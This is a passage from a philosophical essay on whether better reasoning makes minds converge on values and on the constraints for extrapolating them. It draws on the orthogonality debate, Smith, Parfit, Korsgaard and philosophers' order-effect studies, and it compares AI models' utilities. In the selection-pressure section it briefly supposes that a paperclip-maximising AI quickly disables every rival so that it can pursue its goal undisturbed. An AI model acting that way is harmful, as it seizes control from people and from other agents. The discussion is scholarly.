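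In reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* suggests that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether its goal was good, but expects it to judge by its present goal, as his maximiser does when it considers preserving ecosystems. He adds that being clever involves rejecting false claims as well as accepting true ones, so a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. An AI that wants only to win at Go might consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility even if it wins the same number of games. If "utility" means what serves the AI's goal, the claim is false, and a clever AI will reject it for that reason.

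This is a good answer if "utility" does mean that. Müller and Cannon presumably have in mind a claim about what is bad, full stop, and Häggström treats moral realism as a separate issue that could undermine his reasoning. He also makes his position rather too hard to test at one point. An evolutionary biologist, Patrik Lindenfors, asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that some other goal was worthier and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its original goal must have been something like making paperclips until something worthier came along, not maximising them. If we describe every change of goal in this way, no behaviour could count as evidence that clever minds give up their final goals.

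Arbital makes the more practical point that an agent able to build structures around stars to collect their energy is dangerous whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. This is right about danger, but it doesn't help someone deciding whose judgment about constraints to trust, since she may care a great deal about whether a mind is good at judging ends.

But identifying such a mind raises the same problem as defining "wiser". If there is an independent truth about ends, the better judge is the one who finds it. If there isn't, "judging ends well" has to mean judging them under the right constraints, and general intelligence can't determine which constraints are right.

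### Selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from 2026, argues that minds with all sorts of goals are possible, but that only some of them may survive. It accepts that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but rejects the assumption that a mind which keeps improving itself will stay attached to something as trivial as paperclips.

The essay describes several disadvantages of staying attached to paperclips. The maximiser must keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes completely, and it must refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. It must also compete with rivals that aim directly at becoming more capable and don't have these disadvantages. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, the essay concludes that minds that value intelligence itself will probably win. It offers people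 as weak evidence, since an old urge to explore the next valley has led them to map the cosmic microwave background.

Some readers replied that this leaves the orthogonality thesis untouched, because even the strong form is about how hard it would be for someone who understood intelligence to design a mind with a given goal, not about which goals would win a competition. They seem right about the strong form as Arbital states it, but anyone who takes "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" still has to answer the essay.

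The prediction is uncertain. A maximiser can pursue intelligence as a means to paperclips, and Arbital argues that this needn't put it at any disadvantage. The essay answers that the outcome depends on which motives hold up over a long period of competition and self-modification, so a small disadvantage could be decisive. Christiano's model shows how that could happen, but not which goals would be at a disadvantage. One commenter on the essay also suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might beat the very intelligent ones, much as ants flourish without much individual intelligence. It is also unclear how often a new picture of the world changes what anyone wants, since people who lose their faith in God may change their whole lives, but students who learn quantum mechanics usually keep their taste in music.

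Competition could also end early if one system quickly disabled every rival and then made paperclips undisturbed. The essay calls this the strongest objection. It answers that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence, because the winner would have to watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But this shows only that the winner would need intelligence, not that it would want intelligence for its own sake. The essay also concedes that its view would be much less comforting if a system could lock in a trivial goal before selection had time to act.

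If the essay is right about the winners, they might well agree on some constraints. Most of them would presumably like procedures that increase people's abilities, and dislike procedure B if the founding commitments it protects hinder new technology. They could still disagree about a lot, because there are many ways to be more intelligent. A mind that wants ever deeper mathematics may not want everyone extrapolated toward better military strategy.

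Even if more intelligent minds agreed on the constraints, their agreement would not show that the constraints were correct. Suppose communities that use procedure A grow faster than those that use procedure B, until nobody uses B. The last person to use B would have learned that A helps communities grow. Unless she wanted growth, she would have no new reason to think A was better at finding out what she wanted.

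## Arguments that better reasoning would bring minds together

Agreement would be better evidence about which constraints are right if minds reached it by reasoning instead of by outlasting their rivals. Several philosophers expect good enough reasoning to produce agreement, and some expect it among all possible reasoners, including paperclip maximisers.

### Smith's fully rational agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that all fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do, and that if they wouldn't, nobody would have reason to do anything. His definition of "fully rational" is fairly modest and doesn't specify what an agent must end up wanting. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, the agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagines her options adequately, and makes no mistakes about means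 and ends. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she cares whether her desires as a whole are coherent and justified.

Tastes are a problem, since reasoning won't make everybody prefer beer to wine. Smith replies that an agent's tastes are part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if she preferred wine, she would have reason to go to the bar with the good wine. So rational agents need only agree about what to do in each set of circumstances, tastes included.

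Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes but not with everything people care about. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. He calls attitudes like this ideals. To converge fully, Smith's agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share all their ideals. Some ideals have little to do with morality. One person may want to dress fashionably even if she stops caring how she looks, while her sister treats clothes as a matter of taste.

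The sisters already disagree about constraints. If dressing well is only a taste, a procedure that makes someone lose interest in clothes does her no harm. If it is an ideal, the procedure should protect that ideal, or at least not defer to the later self who has lost it. So Smith's full convergence requires rational agents to agree about which goals a procedure may change.

Agents who converged in Smith's sense might still compete, because two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves count as having the same desire. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (Howard 2024) examines a related tension between convergence and reasons that depend on who the agent is, such as a parent's reasons to care for her own child. Two mothers on a sinking ship may agree that a mother should save her own child and still fight over the last seat in the lifeboat. If they had to choose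 an extrapolation procedure for everyone on board, they could rank the options differently because each procedure would help a different child.

Smith's evidence for convergence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* separates his reasoning into two steps. The first is that people agree about more moral questions than they used to, as the decline of slavery suggests. The second is that the existence of moral truths for people to discover best explains this growing agreement.

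Sobel replies that much of this agreement had other causes. The arguments often contained errors of fact or logic, and many listeners couldn't safely object or already shared the speaker's upbringing and moral vocabulary. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even those cases would concern only human beings, while Smith's claim is about every possible agent. Sobel also points out that if agreement among actual people were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

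In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his original attempt to show that rational agents would converge "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and makes his own views coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could not reasonably reject. If ideal reasoners all agree, at least one of the two isn't an ideal reasoner. But Smith can't settle which by asking whose premises are true, because he wanted to explain what is desirable by what ideal reasoners would agree to desire. In 1994 he tried to exclude reasoners who were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now thinks he never managed to define either fault without assuming the right answer.

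This concession seems correct, and it applies to other versions besides Smith's. Shinger and Shcanlon would still disagree even with accurate beliefs and coherent views. A constraint on which premises people may start from could bring them together, but each would want a different constraint.

### Coherent eccentrics

Some goals may be irrational in themselves, even if the agent who holds them is coherent. Derek Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows he will hate the agony when it comes. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational.

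Requiring this man to be consistent does little to correct him. Suppose that on Sunday someone pays him $1 to accept agony on Tuesday in place of a pinprick on Wednesday. By Tuesday the pain is no longer in the future, so he would pay $1,000 to cancel the deal, and the other person could make $999 a week from him. But he can foresee this and leave his wallet with a friend until Wednesday, which won't spare him the agony, but on Sunday he doesn't mind that.

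Sharon Street defends the possibility of such people in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls them ideally coherent eccentrics and accepts that their reasons would depend on their odd values. She thinks the case seems absurd largely because readers imagine an ordinary man who is confused. A fully coherent version would be a very strange creature, and when we picture it in detail, it is less obvious that the creature has made a mistake.

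Smith also required an agent's basic desires to be suitably general. This might exclude the man, since "avoid pain" is more general than "avoid pain except on future Tuesdays". But "save children" is also more general than "save my child", and few parents think that loving their own child most is a failure of reason. A strict generality requirement would exclude many parents but allow the maximiser's desire for as many paperclips as possible, everywhere and for ever, since that is about as general as a desire can be.

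The online essay *Debate morality is objective* appeals instead to ordinary judgment. It describes someone whose odd aim leads them to starve to death and give up a life of joy, and it says that people would call this foolish even if the person knew all the relevant facts. They probably would, and Street's inability to say the same is a weakness of her view. But calling an aim irrational in this sense doesn't tell us which aims are worth pursuing, and someone with such an aim could accept the label and still pursue the aim.

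### Parfit's ideal conditions

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made a claim about beliefs instead of desires. He thought that nearly all of us would have similar normative beliefs if we knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and weren't subject to any distorting influence. He also thought that if people would still disagree deeply in those conditions, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths by intuition.

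Parfit had long been hopeful. In a 1984 passage that Sobel quotes, he says that ethics without religion is so young that nobody can predict whether people will eventually agree about it as they do in mathematics. This is a fair reason not to treat present disagreement as final. As Sobel notes, it also weakens Smith's argument from history, because so much past agreement relied on religious authority.

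Some of Parfit's conditions limit which minds his claim covers. Requiring everyone to use the same normative concepts excludes a maximiser that never considers what anyone ought to do. His claim could therefore be true of creatures that already think about morality even if most possible minds pursued goals such as making paperclips.

The condition about distorting influences is harder to assess. For instance, Ines's verdict on the egoist novel depends on whether she has read it. A moral realist can say that an influence is distorting if it leads people away from the truth. That definition is good, but nobody can use it to identify distortions without some idea of what the truth is.

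A more neutral definition would count an influence as distorting only if it also made people worse at judging ordinary facts. Suppose someone answered a hundred factual questions when rested and another hundred after two nights without sleep. If her score fell from 80 to 55, we would have good reason to distrust any moral views she formed when tired, whatever they were. This test would exclude drunkenness, exhaustion and some kinds of wishful thinking, and people with very different values could accept it. But the novel might not affect Ines's score, and the proud version of Fred may know everything about Steve. If Parfit's conditions allow these influences, agreement looks less likely, and if they exclude them, calling the influences "distorting" relies on a disputed constraint.

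Minds with similar beliefs might also make different choices. Parfit allowed that someone could believe they had decisive reason to do something and not be moved to do it.

### What acting commits a mind to

Christine Korsgaard tries to show that agents already have a shared commitment because they act at all. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly like this:

1. A reflective agent can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs a reason.
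2. She finds reasons in descriptions of herself that she values, such as being a mother or a doctor.
3. She could give up any one of these, but without any of them she would have no reasons.
4. So she must value being a creature that needs reasons in this way, which Korsgaard calls her humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so if her humanity gives her reasons, other people's humanity does too.
6. So she must value humanity in everyone.

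If this works, Ines can't become a thorough egoist without undermining her reason to do anything, even for herself.

Enoch replies in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that a mind needn't care whether it counts as an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which behaves much like an agent but lacks the aim that is supposed to make something an agent. If we tell it that it isn't really acting, it can say that it is happy with "shmacting". Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can opt out of agency, since deciding to opt out is itself an action. Enoch thinks that being unable to opt out doesn't give the mind a reason to care about being an agent. Similarly, a prisoner forced to play chess every day may have no reason to care about checkmate.

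How far this reply succeeds depends on what "agent" means. If an agent only has to make plans and choose means, the maximiser is an agent. But it values its ability to plan only because planning leads to paperclips, so step 4 doesn't follow. If an agent also has to value its agency for its own sake, the maximiser isn't one, but it doesn't make fewer paperclips as a result.

Step 5 is a problem even for people. The egoist Ines can value her own ability to reason and see that Fred has just as much reason to value his. It doesn't obviously follow that Fred's ability gives her a reason to help him. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like the words of a language, can't be private. But that comparison seems to show only that Fred can understand Ines's reasons, and people can understand a burglar's reasons without having any reason to help him.

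Julia Markovits has defended another Kantian argument, which starts from internalism, the view that an agent's reasons depend on what she already values. Sobel reports that Markovits now accepts that she can't assume every coherent agent shares her version of internalism. But she maintains that, even without that assumption, her later arguments show that the alternatives to her Kantian view are incoherent. Sobel thinks she hasn't dealt adequately with people who believe in genuine reasons but reject internalism.

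Since giving up his original argument, Smith has also argued from the nature of agency. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite, for example, is a better parasite the more successfully it feeds off its host. Smith thinks that agents, which act on their beliefs about how to get what they want, can also be better or worse examples of their kind. He argues that facts about agency ultimately imply moral requirements on every reflective agent. This avoids the problem of Shinger and Shcanlon because it doesn't start from anyone's moral premises. But a paperclip maximiser may be excellent at knowing the world and satisfying its desires, so Smith needs a further reason why an excellent agent would care about anyone else's desires. And even if the maximiser were a poor example of an agent, learning this might not move it.

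### Agreement among some possible minds

Smith and Korsgaard want conclusions that apply to every rational agent, so a single coherent agent with eccentric values is a serious problem for them. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a weaker claim in *Moral ~realism* (2024). His "convergent morality thesis" is that some non-tiny share of possible minds, including ours, would approximately agree after extrapolation. He gives this a probability of about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, but says the figure isn't robust. The thesis can be true even if no moral truths exist, because it is about where minds would end up.

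The simplest reason better reasoning might bring minds together is that evolved, social creatures face similar problems and tend to solve them in similar ways when they reflect. Cotton-Barratt's evidence is mainly about humans. Reflection often leads people to answers they could have defended to their former selves, and he expects his views to move towards those of smart people who have thought about a topic for a long time more than theirs would move towards his. When he imagines handing someone control of the universe, he cares less about their current moral views than about whether they would make a serious effort to work out what is right and do it.

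One commenter replies that this shows people share some moral assumptions and ways of making progress, but not enough to end up in the same place. Conformity could also explain the overlap, the commenter adds, in which case we shouldn't expect it in societies we haven't met. Another commenter points out that evolution has often repeated the same solution, such as wings in birds and bats and similar eyes in humans and octopuses. But light behaves the same way for humans and octopuses, whatever their goals. The nearest moral equivalent is probably cooperation. Cotton-Barratt himself imagines one society that values paperclips and another that values staples. Both would probably forbid stealing, because theft gets in the way of making stationery, but they would still value different things.

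Cotton-Barratt suspects that human morality has gone further than this. He thinks much of it developed because it helped people to have and feed more children, but that reflection has since led people to care about other things. If so, he sees three possibilities:

- People end up with significantly different values from one another (40%).
- Many people agree, but because of human quirks that other minds needn't share (15%).
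- People's values converge on something more universal, which some aliens would also reach (45%).

He gives the middle possibility the lowest figure because it is more complicated. It requires human minds to be special in being closer to one another than to other minds. That penalty seems too large. People share nearly all their genes and live in similar bodies, so it is unsurprising that they agree with one another about food more than they agree with vultures.

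In the other, more convoluted route he describes, minds that can never communicate might predict one another's behaviour and act as if they had made a deal, and many of them might then pursue a shared goal. A commenter objects that this is compromise between minds that didn't converge. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that compromise and convergence can be cleanly separated, since learning what the others are aiming for might affect a mind's own reflection. But a mind that helps make staples only because others make paperclips in return hasn't come to value staples.

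The convoluted route may account for much of his confidence. If only the third possibility in the list counts as straightforward convergence, it contributes 45 percentage points. To reach 75%, the convoluted route would have to work in about 55% of the remaining cases (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75). This is a rough reconstruction, because he doesn't say how the figures fit together and the three-way split assumes he is right about human morality. But someone who doesn't count deals as convergence should probably have a much lower credence than 75%.

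### Why reflection may drive people apart

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more pessimistic. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, they ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that many people he talks to expect this, including some with quite anti-realist views.

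MacAskill and Moorhouse give little weight to present agreement. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy, but health is useful for almost any goal. A hedonist and someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants can both support the same hospital. With much better technology, the hedonist might design a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the other might consider nearly worthless.

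People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The pressure eventually changed what people believed, but this example doesn't show that reflection would have done so.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main worry about existing agreement is that people have reflected so little. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together. If they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time. For example, after each takes 100 random one-metre steps, two walkers will typically be about 14 metres apart, and after 10,000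 steps about 141 metres.

This result assumes that nothing pulls the walkers in the same direction. Suppose that before every random step, each walker moves halfway to the same tree, as a good argument might move people towards the same view. The typical distance between them then levels off at about 1.6 metres. So the comparison is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but whether reflection separates people depends on whether there are moral views that good arguments lead everyone towards.

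New facts might sometimes bring minds closer together. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes an egoist and a hedonistic utilitarian who both accept Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but the egoist wanted pleasure for his one future self, and he no longer believes such a self exists. The essay suggests that a reasonable egoist would start to care somewhat about people who are partly him, which would bring him a little closer to the utilitarian. But he could also decide to care only about whoever has his body. Calling the first response reasonable and the second unreasonable requires a standard for revising goals, and the argument about identity doesn't supply one.

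### Realism, anti-realism and convergence

The central argument of *Convergence and Compromise* is that both moral realism and anti-realism give reasons to doubt convergence, though different ones.

If realism is true, there is something for people to converge on. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a very intelligent mind would then realise that some things, such as pleasure, are worth pursuing, and would pursue them if it was really rational. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but expect the true morality to strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate by their nature, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their interests. If they don't, people may learn the truth and ignore it, just as many decide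 that they ought to give more to charity and then don't.

The claim that moral truth would seem alien is the most doubtful part of this argument. A realist may think that the badness of agony is one of the clearest moral truths, and it isn't alien to anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves mention that good experiences might incline whoever has them to believe those experiences are good, which would lead very different minds toward the same view. But agreement that agony is bad leaves most questions about the best future open.

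MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect convergence if anti-realism is true. They focus on subjectivism, and ask whether different people's idealising procedures would all lead to the same values. An objectively correct procedure could achieve this, but they think it would fit poorly with the suspicion of objective correctness that leads people to subjectivism. Enoch makes a similar complaint about idealisation. If each person uses the procedure she prefers, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the results to differ because ethics has many "free parameters", or settings that facts and logic don't determine.

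Two people who become classical utilitarians may still disagree about which experience is best, including experiences that no human has ever had. Suppose a complete view of the best future requires answers to 20 separate questions, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, they will agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The chance would be higher if agreement on one question made agreement on others more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse need nearly complete agreement because they assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. A designer who only wanted people to agree that the future shouldn't contain torture would need far less agreement.

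The procedures also leave some choices open, such as how to repair inconsistent preferences and how far to move from one's present views. Two people who start with the same opinions could therefore reach different conclusions by making these choices differently.

Some commenters on the essay expected that, after reflecting, they would want other people to get what they want too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever. The comparison seems a little unfair to people who already respect others' choices and would protect that attitude during reflection, though protecting it is a constraint that the maximiser won't adopt.

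Much better advice might not lead people to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could eventually let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points. But people may accept only reflection that leaves certain beliefs unquestioned, such as a religion, environmentalism, or the overriding importance of biological humans. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that after countless years of reflection she would give the money to strangers, but still buy the present. Her reflective self could try to explain its reasons, but they might be too foreign to her current way of thinking to persuade her.

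MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Cotton-Barratt, doubt that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to the same narrow target. If people do converge on one, the cause is probably something about the world or the arguments, which could affect other minds too. This is a better reason for doubt than the complexity of the possibility, but it applies only to narrow targets. Human nature may be enough to make people converge on a broader target, such as a future that isn't cruel.

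### Agreement on values and agreement on constraints

Minds can agree on constraints and still end up with different values. The hedonist and the traditionalist could both accept procedure C, which adds only facts, and each keep their own values. Minds can also share values and disagree about constraints, like the two mothers on the ship.

Smith, Parfit and Cotton-Barratt describe what minds would think or want after reflecting well, but a designer has to choose the constraints beforehand. She would first have to decide what counts as reflecting well, unless every procedure led to the same values.

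Smith's original argument implies that his agents would agree on values and, because they must share their ideals, on much of what a procedure may change in each of them. But this agreement wouldn't determine one procedure for everybody if each agent's desires were about their own children. Parfit's claim implies similar beliefs about values, and perhaps about constraints too, if "this is the right way to reflect" counts as a normative belief. It doesn't imply that anyone would act on those beliefs. Cotton-Barratt's thesis implies that some minds would approximately agree on values. Their choice of constraints would then matter less, but the thesis doesn't determine which constraints they should choose.

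Korsgaard's argument is different because, if it worked, it would support a constraint before anyone had reflected on their values. Every agent would have reason to reject procedures that bypass a person's ability to reason, such as brainwashing. The argument would leave values much more open, since Denny could respect everyone's humanity and still wonder how much to spend on a piano. It would also leave some constraints open. The egoist novel works by giving Ines something to think about, so respect for her ability to reason might not settle whether a designer should include it.

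## What observed minds show about agreement after reflection

Nobody has observed a mind go through a full extrapolation procedure, so evidence about what such minds would conclude has to be indirect. Researchers can compare people with more and less training, answers given quickly and slowly, or AI models of greater and lesser ability. If better reasoning leads minds to agree, the more capable ones should disagree less. Their answers should also depend less on how researchers present the questions, because a mind whose conclusions change with the order of the arguments has no single view that it would reach after reflection.

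*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, describes psychological questions that moral realists and anti-realists could investigate together. One is whether people can follow arguments they accept to moral views very different from their own. Another is whether a single series of arguments could bring everybody to the same view. The essay suggests that this depends on whether people share enough values about how to deliberate, so they might have to agree about constraints first. Its author moved from conservative evangelical ethics to classical utilitarianism, and admits to having spent a lot of time around moral philosophers, who are unusually likely to think that arguments change people's values.

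### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers have had more practice at moral reasoning than most people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether this practice makes their judgments more stable. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man in front of it.

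People who see Push first tend to say that pushing the man is bad and flipping the switch is about as bad. Those who see Switch first are more likely to accept flipping the switch and still condemn pushing the man. The philosophers' judgments shifted with the order about as much as everybody else's.

The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, even though all of them had seen every case by then. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that among philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When a second pair of cases pushed in the same direction as the first, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among philosophers with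 a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which a lever drops someone into the boxcar's path. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

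On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 means neither good nor bad, the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. It also changed how many people gave both of their cases the same rating:

| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all respondents | 24% | 45% |
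| Drop and Switch, all respondents | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but neither they nor the philosophers who said they already had a settled opinion about these cases looked more stable. The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time people took. It also changed their answers, with 39% of the reflective group rating the two cases alike, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of order.

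Philosophers were also sensitive to wording. In one case, a programme would save 200 of 800 people for certain, while another had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% did when they described how many would die. In the second case they saw, philosophers' answers moved towards those that other people gave under the opposite wording. This counts against one possible defence, that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. If they had, the wording should have had the same effect in both cases.

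The 2015 study did not replicate the earlier finding that order affects endorsement of the principle of double effect. There was no clear difference between the 59% of philosophers who endorsed it when Switch came first and the 62% who did when Switch came second. But only 66 of them had taken the version of the test closest to the original, too few to rule out the earlier effect. The evidence that order changes judgments of particular cases is therefore much better than the evidence that it changes endorsement of principles. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

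These results count against the idea that general skill at reasoning removes this sort of instability. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite other research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems that have a tempting wrong answer. They also describe experiments by Tobia and colleagues in which people's moral judgments depended on whether they were judging themselves or someone else. The effect was about as large in philosophers as in other people, but in the opposite direction. Philosophers' training may have reversed the bias without reducing it.

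A minute or two of thought is a very poor substitute for centuries of idealised reflection, and if philosophers spent a month on the boxcar, the order in which they saw the cases might stop affecting their judgements. Until someone tests that, the studies mainly bear on constraints. They provide some evidence of real path dependence, but they don't show that people want different constraints. Nearly all the philosophers would presumably say that the order shouldn't matter. A designer who agreed could run a simulated person through two cases in both orders, but ten cases have 3,628,800 possible orders. She would also need a rule for combining the verdicts.

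### Lasting disagreement among philosophers

Philosophers also disagree after long careers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 37% of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. If each philosopher held exactly one of these views, two picked at random would agree about 34% of the time (0.37² + 0.32² + 0.31² ≈ 0.34), close to the minimum of about 33% for three options.

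They agree more about what to do. In the same survey, about 63% said one should flip the switch and 13% said one shouldn't. So people can disagree about theories without disagreeing much about familiar cases, although MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect disagreement about theories to matter more for unfamiliar futures.

The survey probably overstates how much disagreement would remain after ideal reflection. Philosophers can build careers on defending distinctive positions, and they tend to stop writing about a question once everybody agrees on it. But some of the disagreement may come from differences that no argument would remove. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that personality was related to judgments about free will even among experts. If an extravert and an introvert read the same arguments and find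 different ones convincing, reading more arguments may not bring them to agree.

This evidence is mainly about values. Philosophers read many of the same books and test principles against cases in roughly similar ways, yet they reach different conclusions. Part of their disagreement may be about constraints, though, and the survey figures can't separate that part from disagreement about values. Like Giovanni with his expensive suit, a philosopher has to decide whether to trust a principle or an intuition when they conflict, and consequentialists are often readier to give up the intuition.

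### Societies whose values move together

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and tolerance since 1981. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used its results to argue that as people become more secure, they tend to care less about tradition and survival and more about choosing how to live. His argument might suggest that all societies will reach similar values as they get richer.

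So far, values seem to have diverged overall. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart worldwide, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from much of the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values, and the values of neighbouring countries had become more alike.

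Both similarities can be explained without better reasoning. A woman with a pension has less need of obedient children to look after her, so she may come to value obedience less without hearing any new argument for independence. Neighbouring countries often share media, trade and political pressures. They also often share languages, which makes good arguments easier to exchange, so reasoning could still be a cause of regional agreement. One test is whether people's values quickly change back when their country becomes poorer. If they do, the earlier change probably depended more on people's circumstances than on what they had learned.

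In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, the philosopher Patrick Hassan lists other causes of agreement that don't involve good reasoning. In an experiment from the 1930s, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light and gave very different estimates of how far it moved. Their estimates converged when they had to describe the movement in front of a group. People may also agree because agreement is useful, as when a football team settles on one colour for its shirts. Rulers can press for agreement too, as the US government did with the Mormons and medieval Islamic states did by taxing non-Muslims.

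The philosopher Michael Huemer, who like Smith takes growing agreement as a sign of moral truths, thinks such explanations leave out the larger pattern. It would be a large coincidence, he thinks, if separate local pressures had turned many societies against slavery, torture and wars of conquest and towards democracy and votes for women. Hassan replies that one cause could produce the whole pattern without moral truths. For example, norms that fit common human emotions may survive better, or ideas of equality may keep spreading because they protect the many people who would otherwise be at the mercy of the powerful.

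Hassan says the mere possibility of such an explanation defeats the argument from convergence to realism. That seems too strong, since a rival explanation can be possible but unlikely. But the realist still needs the kind of historical evidence that Sobel asked Smith for. Hassan applies his criticism only to ordinary people's moral views, not to agreement among experts.

The survey evidence is therefore about the values people hold now, and gives little indication of what they would value after reflection. It has almost no bearing on constraints. The most relevant question is about which qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience, religious faith, independence or imagination. Parents who answer it are partly choosing how someone else's values should form, and their choices differ between countries.

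### AI models whose preferences become more alike

AI models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask many of them the same questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. For each model, they fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation, so that the utilities predicted the model's choices as well as possible.

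Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by calculating the cosine similarity of their lists of 500 utilities. This is 1 if the lists are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposed. If one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 1, −1 and 0, the similarity is 0.5. They then ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their charts show higher similarity among models with higher scores, including models from different families. Models with similar scores also differed less in their utilities as the scores rose.

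This is evidence that intelligence and goals are correlated among the minds that actually arise, at least those built this way. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend may not have continued in the much more capable ones that exist now.

Measurement noise could also explain part of the trend. The smaller models answered less consistently, which lowers the measured similarity between them. Suppose the stable preferences of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If those preferences account for only 40% of the variation in each model's measured utilities and the rest is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.32. If they account for 95%, it will be about 0.76. The measured similarity would then more than double even though the underlying preferences had grown no closer.

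Many of the comparisons were also easy for any model that understood them. The outcomes included an asteroid devastating the Earth, receiving $10, and receiving $500,000. A model needs some knowledge to rank these sensibly, but agreement about them is little evidence that the models would agree on the questions that divide a hedonist from a traditionalist.

#### Shared training data

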